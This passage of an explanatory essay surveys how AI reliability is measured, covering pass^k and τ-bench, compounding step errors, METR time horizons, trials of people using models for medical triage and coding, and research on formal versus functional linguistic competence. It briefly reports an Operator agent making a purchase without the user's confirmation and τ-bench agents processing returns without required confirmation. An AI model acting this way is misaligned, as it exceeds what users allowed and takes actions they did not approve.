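Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks eight times each, and both succeed in 75% of their attempts. Model A always solves the same 75 tasks and always fails the other 25. Model B has a 75% chance of solving any task on any attempt. The chance that B solves a given task eight times in a row is 0.75^8, or about 10%.

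| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 75% | 75% |
| At least one success in eight tries | 75% | 99.998% |
| Eight successes in eight tries | 75% | 10% |

People can learn which jobs not to give A, whereas they can't count on B for any job. B is still the better choice when trying again takes little time or money and a good answer is easy to recognise, because at least one of its eight tries will almost certainly work.

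### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k tries succeed. To estimate them, researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and average these formulas over all the tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The number of runs, n, has to be at least k.

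For example, suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times. The eight runs form 28 possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Both runs failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56% for pass^2, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

Pass@k became popular for programming, where software can test every attempt and keep one that works. It is less useful in customer service, where a customer sees the first attempt.

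The two measures can differ a lot for real models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, describes 19 software tasks that would probably take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

### The same customer, eight times

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a benchmark for customer service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy while it looks up and changes records. Afterwards, software checks whether the database matches the only correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

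GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance that it solves a task in all of eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had always solved the same 61% of tasks, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. So it evidently solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

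One customer wanted to exchange several items. The shop's policy allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent should have collected the full list first. Instead, it exchanged one item straight away and then could not exchange the rest. Another customer wanted wrong addresses corrected in all orders, but the agent stopped after checking one order.

The grading is imperfect, since an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. GPT-4o is also long out of date, but researchers still use pass^k with τ-bench, for example in *CAST* (2026), which presents a way to train more reliable agents.

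### Why long tasks go wrong

Each step gives an agent another chance to make a mistake. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

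Steps in real work are often not independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands the request in one run out of 20 and then gets every step wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 19 runs. Each step has a 95% success rate, and so does the whole task, however long it is. Dependence can also make things worse, because an early mistake may leave the agent with bad data, so that it fails at later steps it would normally complete.

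The table also assumes that the agent can't fix its mistakes. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its effective rate rises to 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

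An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake in time and can still undo it. A programming error often produces an error message, but a payment to the wrong account may produce nothing unusual. An agent can also misread a visible sign, as GPT-6 Astra did with the missing answers in Epoch's pilot experiment.

### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly. They borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also want to know how a system fails. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total.

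| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its own confidence after each task |
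| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | A language model reviewed the agent's work |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that can browse the web and work with files, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 because another team had found errors in them.

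Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Newer models broke far fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rates. But they remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools well, but many were sensitive to the wording of an instruction. This matters in customer service, where one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan".

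Part of the slow progress may come from how the study measures consistency. Each task's score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Model A in the earlier example would score 1 on every task, including those it always fails, and Model B would score 0.25. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it 60% of the time, its score drops from 1 to 0.04, even though it has become more useful and its pass^k has risen.

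Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy, which suits someone who wants to predict what an agent will do, but pass^k is better for someone who needs the job done correctly every time. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so other kinds of work might show a different trend.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizon combines a success rate with the length of a task, measured by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually works much faster than the expert.

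METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

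- t is the time a human expert needs.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the same kind of formula as PIAAC's, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two values give a β of about 0.56, which makes it possible to extend the curve to higher success rates:

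| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last three rows are only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so in that range a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot.

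A model can consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be a little over 2 hours. This is a reasonable guess because METR has found very similar trends in the two horizons, but it is no more precise than the 12-hour estimate.

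The strongest models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of their designs useful.

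The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task a particular model can do.

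### Success rates on real research tasks

Data from AI companies suggest that horizons are much shorter in everyday work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". The system could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The two announcements are compatible because a system that can do a three-day task may still fail at many shorter ones.

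*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google. If the trend continued, the best model on 1 September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The estimates from OpenAI's and Google's data are only about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7-hour figure was also predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured. And some of the tasks that employees give to agents may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80%.

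Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 33. METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and METR warns that most jobs are messier.

### What success rate does a task need?

The success rate a task needs depends mostly on how bad a failure would be and whether someone will catch it. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to write a report and 15 minutes to check a model's draft, and writes the report from scratch if the draft is bad. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average time is 15 + 60(1 − p) minutes, so using the model saves time on average if p is above 25%.

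A model needs a much higher success rate to make payments unsupervised. Suppose it costs $4 for a clerk to make a payment and $2,000 to correct a wrong one. If we ignore the price of the model and the clerk's own mistakes, letting the model pay unsupervised saves money only if 2,000(1 − p) is less than 4, where p is the model's success rate, so p would have to be above 99.8%.

Rabanser and colleagues draw the same distinction. They think coding assistants became popular despite their faults because programmers review the code. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The US aviation regulator has a far stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

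Checking a model's work takes effort and money. In Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was its unreliability, including the work of checking its answers. In the payment example, a check that costs $1 and catches every mistake is worth paying for until the model succeeds 99.95% of the time. By then, only one payment in 2,000 would contain a mistake, and a checker might well have stopped looking carefully.

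Checking only the doubtful cases would take less work, but the model would have to identify them. If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is perfectly accurate on average but doesn't show which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, the models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest had become worse.

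Showing that a model is reliable enough to work alone also takes a lot of testing. A model that gets one payment in 500 wrong still has about a 5% chance of making 1,500 payments without an error. A company would therefore need about 1,500 flawless trials to be fairly confident that the true error rate was below one in 500. Five runs of τ-bench's 26 valid airline tasks provide only 130 trials.

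## What happens when ordinary people use high-scoring models?

People often get much less out of a model than its test scores suggest. Functional literacy is about what people manage to do in their own lives, so the equivalent test for a model would measure what a person and the model achieve together. Most of the benchmarks described so far test the model alone.

Medical advice is a good area for comparing benchmark scores with real use, because many people already ask chatbots for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

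### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran the trial in late 2024 with Payne and other colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere. A preprint came out in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

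The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
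| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was more likely than the people with a model to name a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at roughly 45%. It chose the right level of care about as often as the other groups.

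The level of care matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. On their own, the models chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who always copied the model's choice would still have been wrong in more than 40% of cases. People who used Llama 3 did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone.

### Where did the information get lost?

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Some of this drop happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain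 was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail probably explains the difference, but the advice to lie down was still bad, because the doctors' list for this scenario also included meningitis, which can cause all three symptoms that both participants mentioned.

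The models made other mistakes that had little to do with the participants. In one conversation, a model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

An even larger drop came when participants gave their answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations but in only about a third of the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

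The models' answers are partly the cause, since a list in which two thirds of the entries are wrong is hard to use without medical training.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Human trials are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. The customers in τ-bench and the colleagues in ORGWorld are simulated this way. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play a patient without medical knowledge in 300 conversations, using the same scenarios and the same three models.

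The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less than real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

The simulated patients were more successful than the real participants, and they also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. Their results had no relationship to those of the real participants for naming conditions, and a weak one for choosing the level of care. Researchers therefore couldn't correct the simulated results just by lowering the scores.

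A model's high score on exam questions also didn't mean that people did well when using it. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions, while participants who used it scored below 20% in the experiment.

*ChatBench* (2025) found a similar problem outside medicine. It compared the accuracy of models alone, people alone, and people using a model. A formula that used both of the separate results predicted the joint accuracy on a question only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.55 or 0.63 depending on whether people tried the question themselves first. A large gap between two models could shrink considerably once people used them.

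### The model, the user or the product?

A bad result can have three causes, and each calls for a different test:

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Give it the full case, without a user |
| The user leaves out what matters or doesn't recognise good advice | Compare the full case, the conversation and the user's final decision |
| The product doesn't ask | Keep the model the same and change how it runs the conversation |

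The Oxford trial shows that the models' lack of skill was not the main reason participants named so few conditions, but it could be the main reason they misjudged the level of care needed. Newer evidence suggests that models released after 2024 still have trouble judging this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, with no human user involved. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek medical care within 24 to 48 hours.

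Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the problem of incomplete descriptions. They entered real patients' accounts of their symptoms themselves and showed the resulting advice to 600 people in Germany. Half saw an answer from ChatGPT, and half saw one from Ada, an app built specifically for assessing symptoms. The participants chose a level of care before and after reading the advice:

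| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, all cases | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT, all cases | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada, cases that needed only self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT, cases that needed only self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% |

People were able to use good advice, since Ada helped them. Most people who changed their minds after using ChatGPT chose more urgent care. In separate interviews, one person who had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent was confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. The trial took place in March 2024, so its result for ChatGPT is out of date, but the trial still shows that the form and content of advice matter even when the system has all the information it needs.

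The best evidence on whether AI products ask users enough questions comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which recruited people through the Fitbit app to discuss their own symptoms with an AI agent. The study randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of the agent. One worked much like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a final list of possible diagnoses.

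An answer counted as correct if the agent's top five possibilities included the diagnosis the person reported getting from a clinician. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between interviewing versions that worked through the standard questions doctors learn (77.5% correct) and those that chose their own (72.1%).

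The versions differed in their instructions, so the model's medical knowledge and the kind of person using it are unlikely explanations. Dropout may complicate this, because only 13,917 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation. If impatient users gave up on the interviews more often, the people who remained may have been unusually good at describing their symptoms.

This finding also makes it harder to blame the users in Oxford for what they left out. A patient can't be expected to know that it matters whether a headache began suddenly, which is why doctors ask. Breda and colleagues point out that the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. Even when a chatbot asks, the user may miss the question. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of someone who writes "I feel dizzy" and gets a long reply with the important question at the end.

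However, asking more questions does not guarantee better answers. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave the model Qwen either the specific information it needed or random information about the same 105 cases. Qwen decided more often with the specific information, but the share of all cases it decided correctly was 43.8%, compared with 38.1% with random information, a difference that could be due to chance. When it did decide, it was right about two thirds of the time with either kind of information.

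### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with current models, so it is unclear whether the overall gap has narrowed. Google's results suggest that a product can recover much of the information that users would otherwise leave out, even with a model as old as Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list of diagnoses, not what people did after reading it. In Oxford, more was lost between the conversation and the participant's answer than between the scenario and the conversation.

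Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped the Oxford participants much with naming conditions, because the models already named them almost perfectly on their own. It could help more with choosing the right level of care. A newer model might also explain its advice more clearly or suggest fewer wrong conditions, but only a trial with real users can show whether that changes their decisions.

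### Do professionals get more out of a model?

In one recent trial, medical students diagnosed written cases much more accurately with a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 68 students were randomly assigned, half to work with a model and half without. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.

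The trial was small, and the students worked from written cases. But the Oxford participants did too, and a model didn't help them. The students probably knew which details to pass on and could tell whether a suggested disease fitted the symptoms. They also had a lot of room to improve, because few could solve the cases alone. The two trials used different cases, so the comparison only suggests that medical training explains why a model helped one group and not the other.

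Training does not always produce such a large benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another trial, 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher on decisions about treatment and care with GPT-4 than without it, but took about two minutes longer per case.

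In real clinics, a model can improve clinicians' work without measurably affecting patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya with 103 clinical officers, who treat patients there after a three-year diploma. About half had a model that checked their notes during the consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. Experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 consultations found that the officers with the model more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

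However, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a trial with more than 9,000 patients could not detect a modest benefit.

The officers also left much of the good advice unused, as people did in Oxford. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers fully followed only 19.5%, and the experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

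The opposite mistake is to follow bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions with a model that was sometimes wrong. The model improved their accuracy, but they also relied on it when it was wrong. Designing a product so that users follow its advice more often would therefore help only if the advice was nearly always right.

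### Were programmers really slower with AI?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. They chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts 38%, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

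METR examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, including the size of the projects, their high standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that getting a large benefit from these tools takes much more practice than people assume. If so, the slowdown was partly due to the developers' lack of practice, and both they and the tools have had time to improve.

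METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its results point towards a speedup:

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

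Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR is more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

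A trial can miss a large benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to one hour each, saving 45 hours out of 100. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

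Newer estimates are higher and less rigorous. Respondents to a survey that METR published in May 2026 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's first trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but the developers' mistake in that trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group.

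METR also tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups for seven people ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

A faster programmer may also create more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The teams may still have been better off, because a large percentage increase in a small number of bugs may matter less than a modest increase in output. But a study that times only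 the person using the AI will miss the extra reviewing, bugs and incidents.

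## Do language models master the form of language without its use?

Early language models mastered the form of language without its use, but the best current ones can also reason about much of what they write. GPT-2 (2019) produced grammatical English that often made little sense, whereas today's models prove mathematical theorems. Researchers now argue more about why a model can explain a rule correctly and then break it. Either the model never understood the rule, or it can follow the rule but doesn't always do so. Many of models' failures on workplace tasks raise the same question.

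### Two kinds of linguistic competence

The closest scholarly relative of the literacy comparison comes from cognitive science. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence:

- **Formal linguistic competence** is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. They also say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the noun next to the verb is singular.
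- **Functional linguistic competence** is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It depends on abilities that are not specific to language, such as logical and mathematical reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation and understanding other people.

The distinction rests on evidence from the human brain. Scans show a network of areas, usually on the left side, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

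A scan shows that an area is active, but not that a task depends on it. Brain damage provides better evidence of whether it does. People with global aphasia have lost almost all ability to speak or understand language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes three men with large left-sided brain injuries who had severe trouble with grammar but could still calculate.

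The opposite pattern also occurs. People with semantic dementia can still speak, but they may no longer know that pumpkins are orange, even when a tester uses pictures. Together, the two patterns suggest that the brain handles language and thought separately. The first pattern alone might simply mean that language is easier to damage than thought.

Some neuroscientists dispute this. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite critics who think the research relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who reject the division altogether. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults would not show that language and thought develop separately. Mahowald and colleagues accept that language helps thought develop. For example, children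 who get access to language late also learn to reason about other people later.

### Were the models only good at form?

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had largely mastered formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy. BLiMP, a test of grammar, checks whether a model prefers "The truck has clearly tipped over" to "The truck has ever tipped over". A model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. On the functional side, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still made mistakes with large numbers. Models could also write incoherent passages such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

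Mahowald and colleagues left open the possibility that models could achieve functional competence, but thought that learning to predict the next word was probably not enough. They thought models would need separate mechanisms for language and for reasoning. Developers could build in these mechanisms, or the mechanisms could emerge during training.

The arithmetic examples are now badly out of date, but models still seem to learn grammar first. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked a model called OLMo 2 during training. The model scored above 80% on every part of BLiMP within 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, but it needed at least 300 billion before it did reliably better than chance at working out what a character with a false belief would think.

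Much stronger models are still uneven at reasoning about people. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what characters would do, given what the characters knew. Most models did little better than guessing, while people scored 0.92. GPT-5 did not clearly improve when it reasoned for longer.

Three of the researchers behind the original distinction between form and use have since described its boundary as "somewhat elusive". *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) treats early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of form without use. The boundary is hard to draw because patterns in text also carry a great deal of knowledge about the world, and researchers disagree about how much of it a model can learn from text alone.

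Two studies examined whether models separate formal from functional language tasks internally, as the brain does. Hanna and colleagues tested five models on ten tasks. The parts of a model that handled formal tasks overlapped little with those that handled functional tasks, but the parts that handled different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another. They found no single language network, although the parts that handled one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

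Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a clearer separation in six larger models. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they altered a problem just enough to change its answer, for example by replacing 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons mattered most to the difference. Tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas.

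Han and colleagues then interfered with the neurons that mattered most for a language task. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4 percentage points, while accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by less than half a point. The models made grammatical mistakes but still reasoned mostly as before, much like some people with aphasia.

The three kinds of reasoning also depended on largely different neurons. Han and colleagues therefore think the word "functional" covers several distinct abilities, and a model may be strong in one and weak in another.

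### A kind of thinking, not a standard of work

In this research, "functional" describes the kind of thinking a task requires, not how well a model does a job. A model that solves a FrontierMath problem shows functional linguistic competence, because mathematics is a form of reasoning. In the comparison with literacy, the same result counts as technical capability, because the problem is specified in advance and its answer can be graded.

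Technical literacy is also different from formal competence. People who have never learned to read are not technically literate, but they normally have full formal competence in the language they speak.

The research on form and function therefore can't show whether a client would accept a model's tax advice. It does give a good reason not to infer sound reasoning from fluent writing, an inference Mahowald and colleagues call a fallacy. The inference is usually safe when people make it about one another, because almost everyone they talk to can do both.

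### Explaining a rule and then breaking it

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but it used a word that didn't rhyme when asked to write in that scheme. Asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages that were supposed to look prosperous from outside. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept when it correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a person, but does not understand the concept.

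A few questions can be enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher can discover the mistake by asking for a definition.

Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a smallest possible set of questions for which the following holds:

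if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets all the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h, the ones a person could have. A model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, get the same questions right and still be wrong about other cases.

To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Of the models' definitions, 94.2% were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts by deciding whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

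The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that are wrong, counting only concepts that the model has defined correctly. In the classification task, where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues double the share:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 1 then means that the model did no better than guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
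| Deciding whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The models differed considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 0.23 for producing examples, and Qwen2-VL had 0.62.

### Do people pass the same test?

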